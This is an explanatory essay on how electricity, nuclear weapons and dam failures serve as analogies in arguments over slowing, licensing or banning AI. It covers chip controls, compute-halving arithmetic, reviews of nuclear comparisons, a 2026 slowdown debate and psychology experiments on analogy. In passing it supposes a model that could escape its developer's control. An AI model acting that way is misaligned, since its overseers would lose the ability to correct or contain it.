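# Dam failures, electricity and nuclear weapons as analogies in arguments over restraining dangerous technologies

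## What an argument from past technologies claims

Arguments over whether to slow, license or ban a dangerous technology often draw on the history of earlier technologies. Many of these arguments now concern artificial intelligence (AI), particularly general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of work. Some people say that AI should spread through the economy as electricity did, with society learning to handle the dangers along the way. Others say that governments should hold it back as they held back nuclear weapons. Still others point to dams, which some governments began to regulate seriously only after a collapse killed people, and conclude that the rules for AI should come before its first disaster.

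These are only a few of the analogies in use. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave and a new kind of fire, although Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear comparison has become dominant. In each analogy, the known past case is the source case, and the new case someone applies it to is the target case. A disanalogy is a difference between the two that bears on the conclusion.

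Electricity reached most American homes and factories between about 1880 and 1950. It killed people by shock and fire from the start, and engineers, insurers and inspectors made it safer while people were using it. Economists class it as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. The label describes how widely a technology spreads and what effects follow, not how dangerous it is. Wide use still matters to arguments over restraint, because limiting a technology that everyone uses also restricts its harmless uses.

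Nuclear weapons followed a different course. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the plan failed at the United Nations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, and most states have never built a bomb. Robert Reich (2026), a former US labor secretary, asks why AI should be treated differently from nuclear weapons, which no corporation may develop on its own.

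The St. Francis Dam in California collapsed in March 1928, hours after its chief engineer had inspected it, and the flood killed several hundred people. The state placed dams under the supervision of a public engineer the next year. People who want early rules see waiting for a disaster before regulating as the mistake to avoid. In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray (2026) makes the same case without using dams as an example, asking developers to test for risks and limit autonomous actions before failures become routine.

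### Degrees of restraint

Restraint means any deliberate limit on developing or using a technology. The word covers measures of very different severity.

| Degree | What it demands | A past instance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Work continues, but makers must meet technical or reporting rules | Wiring codes for buildings |
| Licensing | Nobody takes a given step without prior approval | Certification of new aircraft |
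| Control of inputs | Authorities track or ration something the technology needs | Safeguards on enriched uranium |
| Pause | Work of a certain kind stops for a time, or until someone meets a condition | The 1974 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments |
| Ban | Work stops, with no plan to resume | The Chemical Weapons Convention |

California's Senate Bill 1047 belongs in the first row. It would have required risk assessments for highly advanced AI models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to pre-empt catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

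Who does the restraining also matters. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates restraint by one developer from restraint by several together. A company that is ahead of its rivals can "burn a lead" by using its head start for safety work, or it can drop out of the race. Burning a lead gives it only as much time as the lead is long, and dropping out leaves the remaining developers at work. These limits explain the interest in collective restraint, through domestic law or treaties. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about domestic law. A national regulator can read a company's secrets in confidence before approving its next step, whereas rival states would expect an international inspector to leak them. He also prefers a regime that sets conditions at each new level of development, and lets work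 proceed once a developer has met them, to a single long pause.

An argument from a past technology should compare the same degree of restraint in both cases. Evidence that licensing made dams safer supports licensing, but does not show that a ban would hold. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not an example of a total ban either, because it left five states with their weapons and promised the others access to peaceful nuclear technology.

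### The form of the argument

In its barest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument by analogy notes that two things are alike in certain respects, adds that one of them has a further feature, and infers that the other has it too, or has something like it. The premises lend the conclusion some support but never guarantee it. An argument about policy needs more than this, because the further feature is the result of something people did. Written out, it runs:

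1. The source case had features F.
2. Because of F, policy P had outcome O in the source case.
3. The target case has features F.
4. So policy P will have outcome O in the target case.

Premises 1 and 3 together describe a similarity between the source and target cases. Premise 2 is a causal claim about the source case, and only historical evidence can support it. The step from 3 to 4 also relies on the unstated premise that nothing else about the target case will stop P from working. Public debate tends to focus on the similarity and leave the other premises unspoken.

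John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such a comparison in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is the set of features of the source case that are not yet known to be present or absent in the target.

Counting similarities and differences is not enough to judge an analogy. John Stuart Mill came close to relying on such a count when he held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein offers a counterexample. "Has the same color as," applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. Each relation holds between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C if it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of one color often gather in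 groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* concludes that many shared properties do not by themselves support any particular further one, and that the reasoner must add premises.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed what those premises should be. She set the two cases side by side in columns, calling the likenesses across the columns horizontal relations and the connections within each column vertical relations. Her causal condition requires the vertical relations to be causal, meaning that the shared features help produce the outcome rather than merely accompany it. Her no-essential-difference condition rules the analogy out once people learn that the target lacks the properties that matter causally in the source. For example, physicists had long reasoned from fluid flow to heat conduction. On Hesse's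 account, that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account is more like a procedure. The advocate first states how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the source case (the "prior association"). Advocate and critic then ask whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target case (the "potential for generalization"). A single critical disanalogy defeats the argument, no matter how many similarities there are.

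Which differences are critical depends on the argument's conclusion, and on this point Bartha's account improves on Hesse's. Gibbons notes that a company can release a powerful AI model to the general public and that this has no nuclear equivalent. The difference is critical for an argument that export controls will keep AI out of the wrong hands. Gibbons also compares the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few chief executives over the release of AI models. The difference does not weaken that comparison, which is about the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

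A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes lend some support to the idea of life on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, yet the case for life is better for the warmer planet, because cold hinders life. Similarly, great powers were rivals over nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, as the United States and China are over AI now, and in both cases the rivalry makes an agreement harder to reach.

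Hesse's causal condition is arguably too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, from the color of the light to the melting of metals, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and the attraction to points. But Franklin closed with "Let the experiment be made," and the experiment was feasible. Nobody can test an AI treaty in a laboratory before adopting it, so an argument for one depends much more on its account of causes than Franklin's did.

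### Four uses of a past case

People who bring up a past technology do not always intend the full argument. *A causal approach to analogy* (Pietsch) distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and finds that much of this research does not depend on a close match between AI and nuclear technology. Separating four uses of past technologies helps in disputes over restraint, because different evidence defeats each one.

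A prediction needs all the premises above. The argument that technical standards will make AI safe because they made electricity safe is a prediction. A critic can reply that the standards may not have caused the fall in deaths, that they may have worked because of some feature AI lacks, or that other technologies with the same features and the same policy had worse results. This last reply moves from one case to a reference class, the set of past cases from which people take a rate or an expectation for a new one. Predictions from a single history are weak anyway. Hatz relays the complaint of several scholars in the field that the nuclear age happened once and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

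A proof of possibility needs only one genuine instance. If an opponent says that no society ever holds back a useful technology, that instance refutes the claim, whether or not it resembles AI. A 2022 essay on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, lists many candidates. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses the same kind of argument against the belief that a lasting ban on AI progress would require a global police state. It argues that the fears behind that belief have not come true for other technologies. A critic can defeat such a proof by showing that the instance is not genuine, for example because the developers gave up on a machine that would never have worked. The critic can also narrow the original claim to technologies that are cheap to copy and profitable at every stage, and the proof then needs an instance of that kind.

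Possibility arguments can also concern foresight. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* cites the case of Mount St. Helens, where geologists were reasonably confident of an eruption even though they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes. The case shows that experts can sometimes foresee a disaster without a record of similar ones, but it would take evidence about AI to show that the experts who fear it are right.

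A warning uses a past failure to identify a danger worth checking for. On one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The lesson for AI is that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* applies this method to thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong, pairing them with things that have already happened. A warning does not depend on the failure being likely to recur, so a critic has to show that it could not happen the same way in the new case, or that the old failure had a different cause. Differences between the cases can strengthen a warning. If a measure barely worked for uranium, which inspectors can detect, it may well do worse for software.

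Hatz adds that bold proposals from the 1940s legitimize bold proposals now. This is a limited possibility argument, because the Baruch Plan failed. The plan shows that governments can seriously discuss giving up control of a decisive technology, but not that they will agree to do so.

An illustration only makes an idea easier to understand. Kolt (2024) remarks that nobody asks civil engineers to build "safe bridges," because safety is part of what building a bridge means, and complains that AI developers treat it as an afterthought. The comparison explains an attitude but is not evidence that bridge builders' habits would work in an AI company. The Institute for Law & AI holds that an analogy cannot in a sense be "wrong," only more or less suitable to a purpose. That is fair for illustrations, which can be misleading but not false, but far too generous for predictions. A comparison is only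 an illustration if the argument keeps all its premises when the comparison is removed.

### Chips and uranium

One nuclear comparison is specific enough to take through the premises. It concerns the advanced computer chips on which developers train AI models.

1. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, physical and very hard to make.
2. Because of this, controls on those materials slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.
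3. The most capable AI requires large numbers of advanced chips, which are also scarce, physical and very hard to make.
4. So controls on chips will slow the spread of dangerous AI.

The positive analogy is strong. Carlsmith notes that the supply of cutting-edge chips depends on a handful of companies, such as TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that make them, and that the data centers are large and use a great deal of power. Premise 2 is plausible, but alliances and lack of interest also kept states from building bombs, and a careful advocate would have to separate the effects. Hatz reviews 2024 work on the idea by Girish Sastry and colleagues, who concede two differences. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and once someone releases a model's trained parameters, others can obtain the model without repeating the training.

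The argument is weakest at premise 3, because the feature it names changes over time. Physics limits how far better design can reduce the amount of fissile material a bomb needs, but the computation needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that it halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If the leading developers pause, an outlaw project with a share *s* of their computing power catches up after log₂(1/*s*) halvings. With a tenth of their computing power, that takes 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years; with a hundredth, it takes 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. The project with a tenth would need about 17 months if the halving time were 5 months, and nearly four years if it were 14.

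These figures assume that the rate of improvement stays the same during the pause. Carlsmith expects a pause to lower it, since fewer people would work on the problem and they would have less computing power for experiments, but automated research could raise it. He concludes that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably confident of holding off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but that algorithmic progress may make a pause lasting decades fail. The comparison with uranium therefore gives some support to a control meant to delay these systems by a few years, especially if its limits on computing power tighten as algorithms improve, but very little support to a permanent ban.

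## Who compares AI to electricity, nuclear weapons or dams, and what they conclude

The advocates of chip controls spell out their premises, but few other people who compare AI with an older technology do. Most comparisons appear in speeches, essays and opinion columns, where a sentence or two of history replaces a full argument. Two reviews have collected many of these comparisons.

### Two reviews of the comparisons

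Matthijs Maas compiled a catalogue of 55 analogies for AI, published by the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them by what they emphasize: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Electricity and nuclear weapons both appear under use. People who call AI the new electricity emphasize how many industries will adopt it and who gains from the change, while those who compare it to nuclear weapons emphasize races between states and the spread of the technology between countries.

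Maas holds that the choice of comparison can influence policy at every stage, from which inventions attract investment to how judges read a statute. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over AI image generators, for example, described the models as collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics of that description compared the models instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The first comparison implies infringement, while the second implies that training is fair use or that copyright law does not cover it. Calling data "oil" implies that it belongs to whoever extracts it, while calling it "labor" implies that it belongs to the people who generate it. These cases show people choosing comparisons that favor their side, but they are much weaker evidence that a comparison changed anybody's mind.

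Hatz's review covers only nuclear comparisons. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works, and added others from their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations. These rules make sense for a review of lessons, but they favor authors who already believe that nuclear history has something to teach, so the 43 works cannot show how many researchers reject the comparison.

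Hatz found that the works address four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history used | One lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission to the failed postwar plans for international control | Secrets leak, so developers should not leave safety research until just before they reach powerful AI |
| International security | Deterrence and the arms race | Rival states could deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure |
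| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, and arms control treaties | Inspectors should concentrate on things they can verify, such as chips |
| Domestic safety regulation | Oversight of nuclear power plants | Developers should have to show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance |

Her finding that much of this research does not depend on a close match is most convincing for works that only borrow a concept. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," each power could attack the AI infrastructure of a rival that sought dominance through superintelligence. The borrowed concept helps describe the new situation, including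 how it differs from the old one. For example, states would threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

The finding is less convincing for some of the works that Hatz classes as cautionary. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, examined how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that even with that level of security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak at a similar rate, and the leading team would have very little time for safety work at the end. His conclusion is a prediction that depends on AI secrets leaking much as bomb secrets did. Hendrycks's proposal also becomes a prediction once somebody claims that such threats would keep the peace.

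Hatz also notices that early studies often looked at the 1940s, when scientists feared a weapon that did not yet exist, while more recent ones tend to look at later arrangements such as the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She suggests that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can study it.

### Electricity and "normal" technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have developed the comparison with electricity further than anyone else in the current debate. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe today's AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future and argue that people should treat it that way. They base the prediction on a distinction between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. These happen at different speeds, and adoption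 is slow, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

Factory electrification is the usual example of such a delay. Steam-powered factories had one big central power plant. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, relays the argument that early attempts to electrify them brought little advantage, and that the gains came later, after owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor around the work. On this view, a company that buys an AI model is like a factory owner who has replaced the steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else.

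Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they warn that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This conclusion does not follow from the slow electrification of factories, which shows nothing about how quickly a criminal could use a new tool. They accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their argument about jobs rests on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability,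 because an attacker does not have to wait for any organization to adapt.

For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor draw their analogy from computer security. The internet made new kinds of attack possible, including worms that spread by themselves and did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded with better operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, but did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a mainstay of defense. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the harm.

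Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a case in which restraint went wrong. The US government once treated encryption software as a dangerous export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. This history supports their preference for resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But the example favors their view, because encryption is mainly a defensive technology. A critic could reply that defenders against biological attacks have nothing like a software update that reaches millions of machines overnight. For these attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which make the later steps of an attack harder whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

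Narayanan and Kapoor object to the nuclear comparison on grounds of enforcement. Non-proliferation took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This looks too strong given the case for chip controls, but the objection is much better as a point about access. Anyone can download, copy and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the best. Restricting chips can delay the next model but cannot recall a published one. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, but they object to the model licensing and publication limits that they think governments would need to keep dangerous capabilities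 out of circulation altogether.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of its effects. The 2025 essay called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and rejected any sudden takeoff. In the new paper they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure progress toward it. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. This possibility matters to the comparison with electricity because electric motors never helped to invent better motors. Automated research could greatly speed up the first of the three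 stages, though companies would still have to reorganize.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay puts AI in the wrong reference class. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI normal or continuous with earlier technologies. The reply rejects the comparison with electricity but still opposes a slowdown. It concludes that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

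The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) concludes that a single agency for all of AI would be a mistake, as would a moratorium. It observes that no industrial country regulated electricity as a single technology. A Department of Electricity founded in 1900 would have had to write rules for houses, airplanes, telephones, toys and toasters. Governments instead put wiring rules in building codes and appliance rules in product safety law. The essay contrasts this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which from 1946 supervised every military and civilian use of atomic energy. Many energy analysts blame the commission and its successor for the slow licensing of nuclear plants.

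This is a good argument against a single code for every use of AI. Many dangers do arise in a particular use, and medical device regulators know more about a diagnostic program than a general AI agency would. But the argument assumes that the hazard comes from the use rather than the model. If a model can help someone build a weapon, or can escape its developer's control, the hazard exists before anyone builds a product, and regulators of individual products cannot catch it. The Spectator Australia half-jokingly makes an exception for this case, advising against a moratorium unless one believes "apocalyptic fears about malevolent superintelligences." People who want a moratorium generally do have such fears, so the history of electricity cannot settle their dispute with the essay. The essay does not favor leaving industry alone, either. It criticizes American lawmakers for giving internet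 companies special tax treatment in the 1990s, and it says that Uber undercut ordinary taxi firms by evading labor law.

### Nuclear weapons

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Today’s AI Threat*, published by Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It calls that analogy misleadingly simple and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous episodes of the arms race. It finds AI more like nuclear winter, a slower and more indirect disaster in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate. The objection is fair when people use the statement to describe what AI will do, but the statement itself only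 ranks risks by importance. It also lists pandemics, without implying that AI behaves like a disease. Such a ranking can support giving AI risk more money and attention, but it does not favor any particular policy.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested an international body for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hatz finds that the IAEA is among the most often discussed and most criticized models in the academic literature. Supporters of this model want a body that would set safety standards, carry out technical research and check that states comply. Critics reply that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and that private companies lead AI development. They add that nothing has yet created agreement about AI's dangers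 the way the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Most of these objections apply to inspection and enforcement. They hardly affect the proposal that an international body should write safety standards, because that doesn't require counting copies of a program. Many of the works Hatz reviews therefore recommend modeling different functions on different organizations, including the IAEA, the UN's climate panel, the physics laboratory CERN and the body that sets rules for civil aviation. Mauricio Baker, who studied the record of nuclear inspections, is more optimistic about enforcement. He argues that inspectors could reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control has managed before, if they concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

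People who want to speed up AI development also appeal to nuclear history. Gibbons points out that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Both compare AI to the successful effort to build the bomb, and the lesson they draw is to hurry. People who propose an IAEA for AI draw on a period a few years later, when governments had the weapon and were trying to contain it.

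In a March *Foreign Policy* article, Chakravorti (2026) asks readers to stop automatically comparing AI to electrification or the Industrial Revolution and to think of it alongside nuclear weapons. He bases the comparison on systemic risk, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. These similarities concern the politics around a technology more than the technology itself. They are reasons to start building institutions early, but they would not help a government choose between an inspectorate, a licensing law and a ban.

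Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks comparing AI to nuclear weapons is now misdirecting American policy. She examines three parts of the comparison that she considers neglected: who commands the technology, how its makers keep it safe, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project. She finds the first useful up to a point because it parallels the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that authority, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision.

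Comparing the release of an AI model to a nuclear launch is misleading about how the harm comes about. A launch order can kill millions of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does damage later, if strangers use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A second person with a veto can prevent the deaths by stopping the launch, but requiring a second signature to release a model helps only if the signatories can foresee what other people will do with it. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which a race like the Manhattan Project would deny it.

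### The slowdown debate of late 2026

The argument over the pace of AI development became national in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asks developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He opens by saying that AI could become "the latest in a long line of technological miracles" and that, like many earlier technologies, it brings risks. An opponent of any slowdown could open with the same points, because nearly every technology has brought both benefits and risks.

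Amodei goes on to argue for a slowdown because, he says, AI has been advancing drastically fast since about the summer of 2026. The history of electricity or the bomb cannot confirm or refute that claim, but it does affect what follows from it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from electrification that society changes slowly and will therefore have time to adjust. Someone who shares Amodei's fears could see the same slowness as the problem, because a society that needs decades to adjust is badly exposed to a technology that changes in months. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the worst dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers do not have to wait for wide adoption, and they propose stronger defenses against those dangers. Amodei also wants slower progress.

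In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and release their models, and on how societies govern them. He therefore rejects the comparison some people make between building AI and rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Because his proposals are closer to aircraft licensing than to a ban, the relevant evidence is the record of licensing.

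Froman, in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*, answered the September essay by comparing AI to globalization, setting out both similarities and differences. Froman is president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, discussed what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about AI, a very different technology. They concluded that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks, and that the same had been true of nuclear weapons. Their conclusion does not call for a treaty, and it is consistent with Carlsmith's greater hopes for domestic law.

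The economic historian Adam Tooze objects to all such comparisons. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people start from uncertainty, turn to history, and settle on a story whose reassuring ending they leave unstated. The nuclear arms race is one of his examples, since everyone who cites it knows that the superpowers managed it. The mistake he describes is close to survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from histories that left someone to record them. Had the Cold War ended in a nuclear exchange, few people would be alive to draw lessons from it, so the fact that it did not is poor evidence that it was safe. However, Tooze's account explains only some uses of analogy, since the signers of the 2023 statement did not mention nuclear war to reassure anyone.

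Kapoor and colleagues object to the slowdown for a different reason. They say many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society, so those critics treat slower progress in AI capabilities as the main protection. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slower progress can provide valuable time, but they want society to rely on resilience as well as on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and other measures. Amodei similarly wants to use the time gained for prevention, but he and Kapoor and colleagues differ over how much of society's safety should depend on the developers.

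### Dam collapses

Dams seem to play a much smaller part in arguments about AI than electricity or nuclear weapons, but the evidence for this is thin. None of the 55 entries in Maas's catalogue is a dam, though he does not claim that it is complete. Hatz searched only for nuclear comparisons. Where the works she reviewed also mention other industries with serious accidents, she names civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance, but not dams.

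One dam appears in the debate as a metaphor, in Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They warn that a single technical breakthrough could make models much cheaper to train and so defeat a policy of non-proliferation, and that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks." Here the dam is the restraint and the water behind it is AI, and the metaphor supports an argument against strict controls. People who cite the St. Francis Dam to argue for strict controls instead treat the dam as the dangerous technology, and the inspector who should have had authority over it as the restraint.

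The dam analogy also implies that a late failure is worse than an early one, because water keeps rising behind a dam. That claim needs its own support when applied to AI. Dangerous AI capabilities build up in a similar way only if developers keep improving their models while everyone else fails to prepare. If hospitals and power companies use the delay to repair their systems, a later failure could do less damage than an earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they say the danger is greatest where nobody also invests in resilience.

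People who argue from engineering and its failures tend to pick other examples. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* takes its title from steam boilers and spoiled food, and Kolt uses the example of a bridge. Several works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear power and aviation, where operators report accidents and near misses and investigators study them. One of these works recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Aviation is a more useful analogy here than a dam that collapsed in 1928, because regulators can learn from a near miss before anyone dies.

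The dam comparison is more useful on timing. Critics of an IAEA for AI say that the world lacks the agreement that followed Hiroshima, and California placed its dams under public supervision only after the St. Francis flood. Both cases suggest that governments find it easier to act after a catastrophe. People who cite dams hope to change that behavior, but to show that earlier rules would have saved lives, they also need evidence that someone could have recognized the danger in time and that an inspector with legal powers would have acted on it.

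## Experiments on whether historical comparisons change people's judgement

Advocates choose comparisons that suit their side. Psychologists have tested whether such comparisons change people's minds, mostly on questions about war and crime rather than technology.

### Borrowed wars

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. The crisis was the same for everyone, but incidental details recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, the refugees used small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention, although none of these details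 affected whether intervention would work.

Gilovich found the same weakness in people judging their own field. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated fictional players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. These samples are large enough to show that the effect can occur, but too small to estimate its size well.

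Gilovich left his students to notice the resemblance themselves, but in public debate somebody usually names the comparison. Before the 1991 Gulf War, supporters of military action likened Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents warned of another Vietnam. *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) examined how people fill in the rest of such a comparison. Just after the war began, the researchers asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Hussein was Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of President Bush, the United States and three other countries. Of the 122 who tried, 42 gave answers complete enough for the main analysis. Thirty-four of those (81%) matched Bush and the United States with a leader and his own country, either Roosevelt and wartime America or Churchill and Britain.

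A second experiment showed how easily the roles can change. Seventy-six students first read one of four short, accurate histories of the Second World War, each with a different emphasis. Among readers who chose a leader and country that belonged together, 11 of the 12 who had read about Roosevelt and America cast Bush as Roosevelt, and 11 of the 13 who had read about Churchill and Britain cast him as Churchill. The other two histories emphasized one country's leader and the other country's war effort. Most of their readers cast Bush as the emphasized leader and chose that leader's country to match.

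The roles of Churchill and Roosevelt suggest different conduct, since Churchill opposed Hitler early while Roosevelt's America supplied arms and entered the war only after Japan attacked it. Nuclear history also offers a choice of roles, either in the race to build the bomb or in the later attempts to control it. But Spellman and Holyoak did not measure whether the comparison with the Second World War changed anyone's support for the Gulf War. They based their remark that it was hardly an exaggeration to say the United States "went to war over an analogy" on published reports of leaders' decisions, not on their experiments.

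They also cite earlier research on analogy, which found that surface likeness strongly influences which past case comes to mind, but that people are fairly good at comparing causes once they have a case in front of them. If that is right, people who hear AI compared with nuclear weapons can probably spot many of the ways the comparison fails, but they are less likely to think of a more suitable case that nobody has mentioned.

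### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on comparisons and policy concern a metaphor rather than a historical case. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one with the same crime figures that described it as a virus infecting the city. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The others proposed social reform. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most cited the statistics.

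In a second experiment, with 253 people online, changing a single word produced a similar gap (71% against 54%). The gap disappeared when people supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, so the word apparently has to describe the problem to have an effect. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter, since it affected which aspect of crime people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor shapes how readers take in the facts that follow. An essay that opens with the atomic bomb might then have more influence than one that ends with it, though nobody seems to have tested this with historical comparisons.

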